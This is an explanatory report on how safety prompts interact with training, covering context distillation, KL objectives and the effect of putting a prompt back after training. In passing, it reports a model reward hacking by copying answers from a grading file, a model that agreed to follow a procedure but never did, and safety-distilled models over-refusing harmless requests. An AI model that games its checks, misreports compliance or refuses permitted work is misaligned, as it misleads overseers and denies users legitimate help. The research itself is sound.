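# Which prompt-based safety techniques still work once the behaviour is trained into a model's weights

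## What are prompt-based safety techniques, and what could happen to them after training?

A prompt-based safety technique is text that a developer gives a language model along with the user's request to make the answer safer. The text might list requests to refuse, describe a careful character for the model to play, or ask the model to review its draft. Prompting leaves the model itself unchanged, whereas training alters it so that the new behaviour appears with or without the text. Since the early 2020s, developers have trained into their models much of what they used to ask for in prompts, so it is unclear what effect the old prompts still have.

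### Weights, prompts and training

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Which token comes next depends on the model's context, which is the text already in front of it, and on its weights. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that are set by training and stay fixed while people use the model. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation to set the model's behaviour. Usama and Chang (2026) observe in *The System Prompt Illusion* that every commercial deployment begins with one, and that it specifies such things as a persona, safety constraints, an output format or a field of expertise.

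Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or decline bad requests. Post-training then teaches it to do both. The simplest form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects examples of good answers and trains the model to reproduce them.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs rather than on example answers. Each output gets a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices and provides the scores. According to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), this usually requires tens of thousands of human judgements or more. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement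 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judgements with a program that checks the model's output, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known solution or running code against tests. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) defines RLVR by these automatically checkable signals. RLVR is the usual way to make a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought (its intermediate working) before it answers.

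A score only approximates what the designers want, so a model can learn to earn it in a way they did not intend, which is called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task that involved searching a 50-megabyte log for certain records and writing out their identifiers, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. In one run, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 listed the files in its workspace, found a grading-system file that already contained the identifiers, and copied them out in two steps.

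### Four families of safety prompt

Self-critique prompts have the model examine its own draft. Bai and colleagues first let a model answer a harmful request, such as one for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. They then asked it to identify "specific ways in which the assistant's last response is harmful", and listed further faults to look for, such as racism and illegality. Next, they told it to rewrite the answer without those faults. These steps can be repeated, and the researchers later used the rewritten answers as training data.

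Refusal and prohibition instructions tell a model what it must not do. They matter most for agents, which are models that can run programs, open files or send messages. One of the instructions in *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of such agents, was "Do not access sensitive personal data without explicit permission."

Persona framing describes a character and relies on the model to stay in it. A typical line is "You are a careful, honest assistant who admits what you do not know." In the best-known early version, described in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) prompted base models with 14 invented conversations, 4,600 words in all. The assistant in them was always polite, helpful and accurate. None of the conversations showed it refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour, apparently because doing so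 fitted the character.

Explicit reasoning prompts are instructions for a model to write out its reasoning before its answer, for example "Think step by step about whether this request could cause harm, then reply." Bai and colleagues found that chain-of-thought reasoning significantly improved larger models' ability to pick the better of two answers on 438 comparisons testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

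Real system prompts usually mix these families, so a study of a whole system prompt may not show which line did the work.

### Why prompts came first, and why developers moved on

Prompts took little effort to write. Two members of the Askell team wrote the 14 conversations ad hoc, before they had built any tests to measure them with. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tells customers in its documentation that fine-tuning can take hours or days and needs labelled data, while a changed prompt shows its results almost at once. Deleting a prompt also restores the earlier model exactly, and anyone can read what the prompt says. Prompting needs no access to the weights, which matters to the many businesses that rent a model from its developer. It still appeals to researchers. *Sysformer* (2025), for example, proposes a system prompt that adapts to each user request so that the model's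 weights can stay frozen.

The model has to process the prompt again in each conversation, and the prompt leaves less room for the conversation itself. Askell and colleagues' 4,600-word prompt comes to about 6,000 tokens by the usual rule of thumb, and their models could take in 8,192 tokens at once, so the prompt filled about three quarters of the space before a user had typed anything. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two other drawbacks, slower answers and the risk that users see instructions meant to stay private. Someone who builds a new product on the model may also leave the prompt out, which removes its protection.

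Even when the prompt is present, it works only if the model obeys it. Developers train models to prioritise the system prompt over the user's instructions, but *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes this ordering as brittle in recent evaluations, with models giving too much weight to the user's request. Even without an attack, models can fail to follow the system prompt. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) cites findings that models follow system prompts inconsistently in long conversations and under complex instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) mentions an evaluation in which Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, always agreed to follow a procedure but never followed it.

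So developers trained these behaviours into the weights. One method is context distillation, which trains a model to respond without a prompt as a prompted model would. Others are SFT, RLHF and RLVR. Askell and colleagues, who had just shown how much a prompt could do, warned that prompt design might not "carry over so straightforwardly" once models were also trained by reinforcement learning. At least one piece of old advice is no longer needed. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company's public rules for model behaviour advised earlier models to show their work on hard calculations, but current models learn to do this through reinforcement learning. The same document says that no training process can cover every situation that arises in real use. Prompts may therefore still help, but this has to be measured.

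### The four-cell comparison

The measurement needs two versions of a model, from before and after the training in question, and two conditions for each version, without the prompt and with it. Take some unwanted behaviour and write down how often it occurs:

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | A | B |
| After training | C | D |

The prompt effect is how much a prompt changes a measured behaviour in the same model. It is A − B before training and C − D after training. A positive number means that the prompt reduces the unwanted behaviour. A − C is the effect of training, measured without a prompt. If C has fallen to about B, the model now does unprompted what it used to do only when prompted, which is called internalisation.

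After training, one of four things can be true of the prompt:

- It *still helps* if D is clearly below C.
- It is *redundant* if C and D are about equal because the unprompted model already behaves as instructed.
- It has *lost its hold* if C and D are about equal although the model does not behave as instructed.
- It *backfires* if D is above C, or if the prompt harms ordinary use by more than it helps.

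An invented example shows how these come apart. A bank runs a chat assistant, and its system prompt contains the line "Never reveal a customer's address." Testers send 100 messages that try to extract another customer's address. Before training, the assistant gives the address away 40 times without the line (A) and 10 times with it (B), a prompt effect of 30 points. The bank's supplier then trains the model further, and the testers repeat the exercise. These are four ways it might turn out, all with made-up numbers:

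| Outcome | C: leaks without the line | D: leaks with the line | Prompt effect, C − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still helps | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Redundant | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Lost its hold | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Backfires | 5 | 12 | −7 |

A redundant line and a line the model now ignores both have a prompt effect of zero, so deleting either would change nothing. If the model leaks 2 times in 100, it has learned the rule; if it leaks 40 times in 100, it ignores the rule, perhaps because the new training rewarded only closing customers' enquiries. C − D is the same in both cases, so the testers also have to look at the level of C. A bank that keeps an ignored line in the belief that it works has a leak it does not know about, and needs a different remedy, such as more training or a filter on the output.

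The cells from before training matter too. If A and B had both been 40, the line would never have worked, so training could not have made it stop working. Without these cells, a reader could also misread a smaller effect. In the "still helps" row, the prompt effect halved from 30 points to 15 because training left fewer leaks to prevent, but the line prevents three quarters of the leaks both before and after training.

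Some backfires do not show up in a count of leaks. For example, the line might make the assistant refuse to give the addresses of the bank's own branches. This is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Testers will find it only if they also send harmless messages. Also, with 100 messages per cell, a seven-point gap like the one in the last row could easily be due to chance.

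### What the published studies leave out

Most published studies fill only two of the four cells. The most common design varies the prompt on finished models, which fills C and D. *Mind the GAP* compares a neutral system prompt with one that adds safety instructions and one that encourages tool use. *Every Model Cheats* runs 22 models under three prompt conditions. This design can show whether a prompt works on the models tested, but not whether training strengthened or weakened its effect.

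In a similar study, Usama and Chang compared the internal activity of 17 finished models with and without each of 20 system prompts. They counted a layer of the model as changed when a similarity score fell below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, persona prompts changed 50% of the layers on average, while safety prompts changed 7%, which was not statistically different from the 5% for near-empty prompts. This small effect is hard to interpret. Usama and Chang see it as a reason why safety prompts are easy to get round, but the models may equally have already learned the behaviour, leaving little for the prompts to change. The 100 test questions were also general ones about facts, reasoning and writing, to which safety instructions had little relevance.

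Other studies compare a prompted base model (B) with a trained model given no prompt (C). *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) did this with a model trained with RLHF and found that the right context could bring the base model's answers close to the trained model's, though the most effective contexts included answers written by the trained model itself. This suggests that training had drawn on abilities the base model already had. The comparison does not include the trained model with a prompt (D), so it cannot show whether a prompt would still add anything after training. Wang and colleagues are among the few who test all four conditions, evaluating each model before and after training, with and without the prompt.

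Comparisons between released models have a separate weakness because the models differ in many ways besides their training method. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and pretraining. V3, trained mainly by SFT, exploited loopholes in 0.6% of runs, while R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, did so in 13.9%. The two are about as closely matched as released models get, but Thaman cautions that their whole post-training pipelines differ. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, calls the result "suggestive evidence" about one model family.

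Some developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of training, which partly fills the gap. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked unintended habits through the stages of one such model, Tülu 3. Habits picked up in SFT sometimes grew and sometimes shrank in later stages, with no clear pattern, but they generally did not disappear. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used the published stages of another model, OLMo-2-7B. Failures on a recall test fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after SFT and ended at 48 after RLVR. The RLVR stage started from a model that earlier stages had already improved, so these results don't show that RLVR does little for recall. The paper warns that such contrasts do not isolate the effect of any one training objective.

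Separating the effects of different training stages requires models trained for that purpose. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained its models in five ways: SFT alone, SFT followed by one of two further methods, and SFT followed by both methods in either order. Using the same design and testing every model with and without a safety prompt would show which kind of training changes the prompt's effect.

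## How does training move a prompt's effect into the weights?

The most direct way to train a prompt's effect into the weights is context distillation, in which a student model without the prompt learns to imitate a teacher model that has it. The two often start as copies of one model, so at first they differ only in the prompt.

### The first context distillation

Askell and colleagues introduced the method to free up the context space that their 14 conversations took up. Training the model on the text of those conversations would risk overfitting, because the dataset is so small, and would have a different effect from prompting with the same text. In their example, a model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, while a model trained on that list becomes good at counting but doesn't learn to begin a new text at 64.

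So they trained the model to match its own prompted predictions instead:

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ pθ(X) )

Here p₀ is the original model, C is the prompt, X is ordinary text from a large corpus, and pθ is the model in training, with weights θ. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The researchers put the prompt in front of a mixture of pretraining text and Stack Exchange questions. They ran their largest model, with 52 billion weights, on this text and stored the probabilities of its 50 most likely next tokens at each position. They then trained models of every size to match those probabilities without the prompt. The smaller models therefore learned from a stronger model as well as from the prompt, so only the largest model's results isolate the prompt's effect.

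Distillation kept most of the prompt's effect. The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many of the team's tests. The two methods also reduced toxic continuations by similar amounts on 1,000 text openings, half of them toxic. People who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues call weak evidence of a small loss.

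*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) generalised this method. In one experiment, the teacher's prompt held a task description and four worked examples, while the student received only the raw input. Averaged over ten tasks, the student's score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 9.0 to 34.7, against 43.4 for the teacher, so about three quarters of the prompt's effect had moved into the weights. In another experiment, a small model learned to add numbers of up to eight digits by writing out its working. The researchers then deleted the working and trained the student on the final answers alone. The student's accuracy without working rose from 0% to 95%, slightly above the teacher's 93%. In a larger general-purpose model, it rose only from 1% to 17%.

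A third experiment shows that a student can learn to rely on the wrong cue. Snell and colleagues numbered four tasks, trained the student to do the task matching the number it was given, and then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. When each number appeared only with its own task's inputs, the student could ignore the number and go by the kind of input. Given a wrong number, it still did the input's usual task with 61% accuracy. Mixing the inputs during training cut this to 16%. Similarly, if the training data for a safety prompt pair caution only with requests that contain alarming words, the student may learn to react to those words.

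### The two objectives

The teacher and the student both receive h, the request plus the answer written so far, but only the teacher receives the prompt, c. T(v | c, h) is the probability the teacher gives to v as the next token, and S(v | h) is the student's. Training should bring S close to T. KL divergence can measure the gap between them in two ways because it is not symmetric.

Off-policy distillation starts from answers y that the teacher has written:

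KL(T ‖ S) = average over teacher answers of [ log T(y | c, x) − log S(y | x) ]

where x is the request. Training changes only S, so the first term is a constant. Minimising the whole therefore means making the teacher's answers as probable as possible for the student, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on those answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm turns it into a sum, and the objective splits into one term per token:

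off-policy loss = average over *teacher* answers of Σ KL( T(· | c, h) ‖ S(· | h) )

On-policy distillation swaps both the writer and the order:

on-policy loss = average over *student* answers of Σ KL( S(· | h) ‖ T(· | c, h) )

The order of T and S matters because KL(T ‖ S) = Σ T(v) log [T(v) / S(v)] weights each token v by the teacher's probability, T(v). This direction, called forward KL, heavily penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens the teacher often produces, but only lightly penalises it for producing tokens the teacher rarely does. Reverse KL, KL(S ‖ T), weights each token by the student's probability. It penalises the student for producing tokens the teacher would not, but lets it drop some of the teacher's likely tokens.

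An invented example has three possible replies to a harmful request. The prompted teacher nearly always declines or offers a safer alternative:

| | Decline | Offer alternative | Comply | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with prompt | 50% | 49% | 1% | – | – |
| Student A | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Student B | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.57 | 0.62 |

A lower KL divergence is better. Forward KL is lower for student A, which keeps both good replies but complies 30% of the time, while reverse KL is lower for student B, which is safe but has almost stopped offering alternatives. *PolicyAlign* (2026), a method for distilling written safety policies, uses reverse KL because keeping the student away from forbidden behaviour matters more than preserving every acceptable reply.

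The direction of the KL divergence and the source of the answers are separate choices. Askell and colleagues, for example, used forward KL on text that neither model had written.

### One training step

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the on-policy procedure. At each step, the student answers a batch of 128 requests without the prompt, using at most 512 tokens per answer. The teacher then processes the prompt, the request and the student's answer together, and computes next-token probabilities at each position in that answer. The training algorithm calculates the reverse KL at every position, using only the student's 256 most probable tokens to save computation. It then averages the results and adjusts the student's weights to reduce that average.

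Suppose the request is for a phishing email and the student opens its reply with "Sure", a word it gave a 60% probability. The teacher, which has a safety prompt in its context, gives "Sure" a 2% probability at that point. The update makes the student less likely to open with "Sure" and more likely to use openings that the teacher rates as more probable. The updated student then generates the next batch of replies, and Ye and colleagues repeat the step 50 times.

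In an off-policy step, the teacher writes the answer and the student learns to reproduce it. This is simpler because developers can prepare all the answers in advance. But the teacher never opens with "Sure", so the student gets no practice at recovering from that opening, which it may still produce in use. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

### What the student learns

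Ye and colleagues compared the two methods on system prompts that earlier researchers had optimised automatically. The medical prompt asks for accurate, well-reasoned answers to multiple-choice questions. The "safety" prompt concerns judging text, not refusing requests: the model must say whether a statement is offensive or hateful, and the prompt tells it to separate fact from opinion, attend to tone and sarcasm, weigh several viewpoints and put its verdict in a set format. Each test had 500 questions, and each teacher was a frozen model of the student's size. The figures are percentages correct:

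| Task and model | No prompt | With prompt | Off-policy, prompt removed | On-policy, prompt removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

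On-policy distillation did better in five of the six rows. With 500 questions, chance alone can move a score by about two points, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence on their own.

Surprisingly, every distilled student beat the prompted model it was copying. Moving the prompt into the weights cannot explain this by itself. The students were also trained on questions from the same task, and the reported scores average each run's three best checkpoints, which favours training over prompting. Without a prompt, Llama-3.2-3B scored 30.7%, below the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. The model therefore probably often failed to answer in the required format, and part of its large gain may come from learning that format. Distilling from a teacher with an irrelevant prompt would show how much training on the task's questions contributes.

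Training on the student's own answers (on-policy distillation) also did less damage to the model's other abilities. Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt from a 7-billion-weight Qwen model into a 3-billion-weight one, then gave the student the medical test. The on-policy student kept its original accuracy and finished about 4 points above the off-policy student. In another experiment, a small Qwen model scored 67.3% on an instruction-following test before it was trained on a text-based game. After training, it scored 67.1% with on-policy distillation and 65.1% with off-policy distillation. On maths, the difference was half a point.

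The better evidence for refusals comes from *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They trained five small reasoning models, giving the teacher one instruction for harmful requests and another, meant to prevent over-refusal, for harmless ones. On average, on-policy training scored 4.0 points higher on a combined safety measure and 3.0 points higher on reasoning than supervised training on answers the same models had written under a refusal instruction. The gains were uneven, with over-refusal falling from 14.8% to 6.4% in the smallest Qwen model but rising from 4.6% to 11.9% in the next size up. Fu and colleagues also chose the teacher's instruction by searching a pool of 30, so a better instruction may account for part of the average gain.

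The teacher and the untrained student disagreed mostly in the first ten tokens of the answer, on openers such as "Sure" and "Here". Supervised training gives equal weight to every token of the answer, though most have little to do with the decision to refuse. On-policy distillation changes little where the two models already agree.

The choice of prompt mattered too. Before training, Fu and colleagues measured how often each of three instructions turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. The rates ranged from 9% to 78% across three models, and in each model, instructions with higher rates led to fewer harmful answers after training. In the four-cell table, a large A − B predicted a low C. Snell and colleagues had found a similar pattern with the explanations in their prompts. The more an explanation helped the teacher, the more the student gained from distilling it (a correlation of 0.75 across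 ten tasks).

On-policy training can only correct what the student writes. In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted maths problems by how often the student solved them unaided. On-policy distillation worked better than off-policy on problems the student solved more than 60% of the time. On problems the student failed in all 128 attempts, on-policy distillation achieved almost nothing, while off-policy distillation still helped substantially. They propose having the teacher rewrite only the passage where the student went wrong, continuing from the student's own words. Most chat models already refuse some harmful requests, so on-policy training can build on those refusals, but it is less suited to teaching an unfamiliar procedure that the model never follows without being told.

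### What gets lost

A fixed change to the weights can only approximate a prompt's effect. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) start from a proof that weight changes can exactly reproduce a prompt's effect on a transformer block, but only if they differ from token to token. They compute a single compromise from a set of examples and write it straight into the model, without gradient training. The compromise worked well for an instruction to rewrite toxic comments politely. In a small Gemma model, 6.2% of the rewrites were toxic, against 6.7% with the instruction in the prompt, though they kept less of the original meaning. It worked much less well for naming a country's capital, where accuracy was 47.6% with the changed weights and 79.0% with the prompt.

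Long prompts contain many instructions, and distillation may transfer some better than others. *Harness-Zero* (2026) distilled the tools, stored notes and skill descriptions that surround a spreadsheet agent. It then checked for individual habits on tasks where the untrained model had shown them only with that support. The distilled agent inspected the file before editing in all 32 such tasks, but read cached formulas in only 28 of 43 and normalised matching keys in 6 of 10. An average score would hide these differences, and in a safety prompt the instruction that failed to transfer might be the important one.

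### Filtering the teacher's answers: Llama 2

Distillation also copies a prompt's side effects, a problem Meta's researchers met when they built the early open chat model described in *Llama 2* (2023). They put short safety prompts such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before requests designed to provoke harmful answers, then trained the model on its replies without the safety prompt. Where annotators had labelled the type of risk, the prompt could also include a plan for the answer. For misinformation, the plan was to refute the claim, add sourced context and point to further reading. These tailored prompts raised scores on a safety reward model, a model trained on human judgements of which answers are safer, more than the generic ones did.

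Applying the method to harmless requests made the model refuse more of them, so Meta used it only on provocative ones. Even there, it made some answers worse when the model's original reply was already good, because the reply generated with the safety prompt tended to dwell on that prompt and raise vague, generic concerns. The researchers therefore scored both replies with the safety reward model and kept the prompted one only if it scored higher, which concentrated the training on requests the model had handled badly. A bland reply would still pass this filter if the reward model scored it as slightly safer.

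According to *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), Meta used a safety prompt in all the Llama 2 report's evaluations even after distillation, and that prompt later became the default in the official code. But Wang and colleagues found that adding a distilled prompt back can lower accuracy.

Newer models show the same side effects. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) trained reasoning models on answers written under a safety guideline and then removed the guideline. Supervised training kept most of the safety benefit, but with more training the models eventually refused more harmless requests. In one case, a model reasoned that it could answer a harmless request but refused in its final reply.

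On-policy distillation can make the problem worse, as the invented student B suggests. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a long set of written safety principles and distilled it into a 4-billion-weight model that handles images and text. On one benchmark, the student's answers beat the original model's on safety 64.5% of the time but on helpfulness only 25% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. When asked about training circus elephants, the original model described the methods and their cruelty, while the distilled one began by saying it couldn't help. The principles had already made the teacher's answers shorter and more cautious, and reverse KL narrowed them further. Adding forward KL restored most of the helpfulness but lost nearly all of the safety gain on that benchmark. Wen and colleagues got better results by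 fine-tuning the teacher on a mixture of principled and fuller answers before distilling it.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Meta's filter added a judgement of the outcome to a method that otherwise relied on imitation. Reinforcement learning relies entirely on such judgements, so the prompt's wording affects training only if the designers give it to the judge.

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, set the two training signals side by side. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each request, and every token in an answer receives the same signal:

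(score of this answer − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

In on-policy distillation each token v has its own:

log T(v | c, h) − log S(v | h)

This signal is positive for tokens the prompt makes more likely and negative for tokens it makes less likely. It gives the student detailed guidance, but on style as well as substance. When Kara and Ersoy gave a teacher model a worked solution to a maths problem as context, the signal was negative for nearly every token of a student answer that was already correct, because the worked solution used different phrasing and steps. Even so, on 30 test problems, distillation from worked solutions reached 30.6% accuracy, compared with 19.7% for GRPO with a right-or-wrong score.

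A model trained on a score can learn any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour the developer didn't intend. Suppose the bank from the earlier example instructs its model never to reveal a customer's address, and to explain how customers can check their own records. If the score depends only on whether the model leaks addresses, a model that refuses every question about addresses gets full marks, even though it never explains how customers can check their records.

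In Wen and colleagues' experiment, GRPO, which trains on scores, matched distillation on safety (63.8% against 64.5%) and avoided distillation's loss of helpfulness, scoring 50.7%. But on another benchmark, GRPO reduced the model's rate of complying with safe requests from 95.0% to 51.8%, while the distilled model complied with 96.6%. Either method would have looked successful if tested only on the benchmark where it did well.

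Reinforcement learning may also fail to absorb information that exists only in the prompt. In *SE-Bench*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 268 functions in a popular Python library nonsense names, so that no model could know them in advance. An 8-billion-weight Qwen model first solved exercises with the documentation in its context. The researchers then trained it on those solutions with the documentation removed, and tested it without documentation on new tasks that each needed one function. The model scored 39.6% after supervised training, 0% after reinforcement learning alone, and 54.4% after supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. When the documentation stayed in the context during supervised training, the model scored 0% when tested without it, so removing the prompt before the weights change is essential to the method.

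Function names are arbitrary facts, whereas most models can already refuse or add a warning, so the gap between the methods is probably smaller for ordinary safety behaviour. It may be wide for a rule specific to one company. Developers often imitate first and then use reinforcement learning. Meta used its distilled answers as a starting point for RLHF, and Bai and colleagues did the same with answers their model had revised in response to critique prompts. OpenAI's deliberative alignment first trains a model to reason about written safety rules, then refines the result with reinforcement learning. In these models the prompt supplied the first version of the behaviour, and reinforcement learning may have strengthened some parts of it and weakened others.

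## What happens if the prompt is put back after training?

Developers sometimes keep using a prompt after distilling it into the weights, as Meta did with Llama 2's safety prompt. When Wang and colleagues tested putting a prompt back, it often made the model worse. If the model had fully absorbed the prompt, putting it back would only waste some context space. They compare this to letting a student who has memorised a textbook consult it in the exam.

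They applied Ye and colleagues' on-policy distillation in 14 settings. In eight, they distilled system prompts into four models for two kinds of question, medical multiple choice and whether a text is hateful or offensive. In four, they distilled rules and tactics into two student models for each of two grid games, Sokoban and FrozenLake. In the last two, they distilled general problem-solving advice into reasoning models for solving maths problems.

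### Context harm

Accuracy can hide much of what a restored prompt does, because the prompt may spoil some answers while rescuing others. Wang and colleagues therefore also measure context harm, the chance that restoring the prompt turns a correct answer wrong:

context harm = P(wrong with the prompt | right without it)

In eight of the 14 settings, the restored prompt was classed as harmful, which this report calls a backfire. In the other six, it still helped or made little difference.

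The clearest case among the question tasks is Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions. The figures are percentages correct, so here a positive prompt effect means that the prompt helps:

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Prompt effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0 | 73.2 | +13.2 |
| After training | 74.8 | 65.3 | −9.5 |

On a test of 500 questions, the trained model got 374 right without the prompt and about 327 right with it, including about 316 that it got right both ways. Restoring the prompt made about 58 correct answers wrong and corrected only 11 wrong ones. The context harm, or the share of correct answers lost when the prompt was restored, was about 16% (Wang and colleagues report 15.7%). With the prompt, the trained model also scored about eight points lower than the original model had. A developer who upgraded to the distilled model and kept the prompt would see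 accuracy fall, and might wrongly conclude that the distillation had failed.

The effects on hateful-text classification are smaller:

| Model | Before: without / with | After: without / with | Effect after training | Context harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.1 / 77.5 | 75.3 / 74.2 | −1.1 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.8 / 74.1 | 73.8 / 77.5 | +3.7 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 / 75.7 | 73.3 / 72.2 | −1.1 | 7.4 |
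| Qwen3-8B | 79.3 / 79.9 | 78.5 / 78.2 | −0.3 | 5.5 |

The three negative effects amount to six or fewer of the 498 test items, which could easily be chance. Llama-3.2-3B still gains from the prompt here, although it lost almost ten points on the medical questions.

### How strong the evidence is

The count of eight includes some weak cases. Accuracy was lower with the prompt in nine settings, but it fell by more than about two points in only four. These were the medical example above and three of the four game settings, where the drops ranged from 11 to 18 points.

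Context harm also lacks a baseline, because Wang and colleagues don't report it for the models before training. Even a useful prompt will turn a few right answers wrong. On maths, the smaller reasoning model had a context harm of 15.9%, but it scored 61.7% without the prompt and 61.6% with it, so the prompt corrected about as many answers as it spoiled. The maths answers involved random sampling, so asking the same question twice without any prompt would also turn some right answers wrong.

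Prompted scores were lower after training than before in ten of the 14 settings, which is better evidence that something went wrong. The largest fall was in FrozenLake, a game where the player must reach a goal without stepping into a hole. With the prompt, the model that served as its own teacher won 75.8% of games before training and 52.6% afterwards.

The results also weaken Ye and colleagues' finding that distilled students outperform the prompted model they copy. In seven of Wang and colleagues' eight question settings, the student did worse than the prompted model. One reason may be that Wang and colleagues averaged the last three checkpoints of each run, while Ye and colleagues averaged the best three.

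These results come from a single training run per setting, on models with at most 8 billion weights. The models were trained by distillation, so the results don't show what happens after reinforcement learning on outcomes. None of the 14 settings tests whether a model refuses a harmful request, including the hateful-text ones that Wang and colleagues call "Safety", so the study leaves open whether restoring a refusal prompt would make refusals more or less reliable.

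### Why the prompted model drifts

The distillation loss includes only the student's output without the prompt, S(· | h). But the student uses the same weights when it has the prompt, so each update also changes its prompted output, S(· | c, h). Training does not correct the prompted output if it gets worse.

Suppose that, in the earlier phishing example, training lowers the unprompted student's chance of opening with "Sure" from 60% to the teacher's 2%. Restoring the prompt might then make no difference, make the already cautious model more cautious, or disturb the answer in some unrelated way, and the loss doesn't favour any of these outcomes.

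Wang and colleagues compared one model's internal activity with and without the prompt as it played 16 Sokoban games. Before training, the difference grew from the middle layers onwards. Distillation reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

The student may also have learned something other than the prompt's content. Hao and colleagues found that distilling simple, generic instructions that contained no task knowledge could produce substantial gains. The gains were generally larger when the instruction made the teacher more certain of its output. If the student has mainly learned to answer more decisively, putting the original prompt back may still change its behaviour.

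Longer answers may make the problem worse. With an 8-billion-weight teacher, larger students showed more context harm than smaller ones on the hateful-text task and also wrote longer answers. Wang and colleagues conjecture that small differences accumulate as the answer goes on, but they haven't tested this.

### No-context anchoring

Wang and colleagues tried to fix this by training the student to match the teacher both with and without the prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B on the medical questions, accuracy with the prompt fell to about 66% within ten steps, then slowly recovered. They attribute the drop to the teacher often having several good ways to answer. The student can learn one with the prompt and a different one without it, so its prompted and unprompted answers can both be close to the teacher's but far from each other.

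Their own remedy, no-context anchoring, ties the two outputs together directly:

loss = on-policy distillation loss + β · KL( sg[ S(· | h) ] ‖ S(· | c, h) )

The added term measures how far the student's prompted output is from its unprompted output. Its weight, β, was 0.5 in most settings. The term reuses answers the student has already written, so it requires only one extra pass through the model per training step.

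Here, sg stands for stop-gradient, which makes training treat the unprompted output as a fixed target when computing this term. Without it, training could also shrink the term by moving the unprompted output towards the prompted output, which drifts. When Wang and colleagues removed the stop-gradient, the results were close to those of plain distillation. When the added term used reverse rather than forward KL divergence, accuracy declined after about 30 steps and ended below that of plain distillation.

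The smaller this term is, the less the prompt can change the model's answers. Averaged over requests, adding the prompt can change the probability of any outcome, such as a correct answer, by at most √(KL / 2). If the average KL divergence over whole answers is 0.02, the limit is √0.01, or ten percentage points.

Anchoring largely fixed the problem in the medical example. With anchoring, Llama-3.2-3B scored 74.7% without the prompt and 75.3% with it, and context harm fell from 15.7% to 1.6%. Context harm fell in 12 of the 14 settings, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 points.

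But anchoring makes the prompt redundant whether or not it was still useful. After plain distillation, the restored prompt still raised accuracy in five settings. Anchoring removed that advantage in four of them:

| Setting | Plain distillation: without / with | Anchored: without / with |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, smaller student | 73.4 / 86.5 | 74.5 / 70.1 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9 / 63.8 | 62.5 / 61.8 |
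| Hateful text, Llama-3.2-3B | 73.8 / 77.5 | 74.4 / 74.4 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 77.4 / 78.4 | 78.0 / 77.8 |

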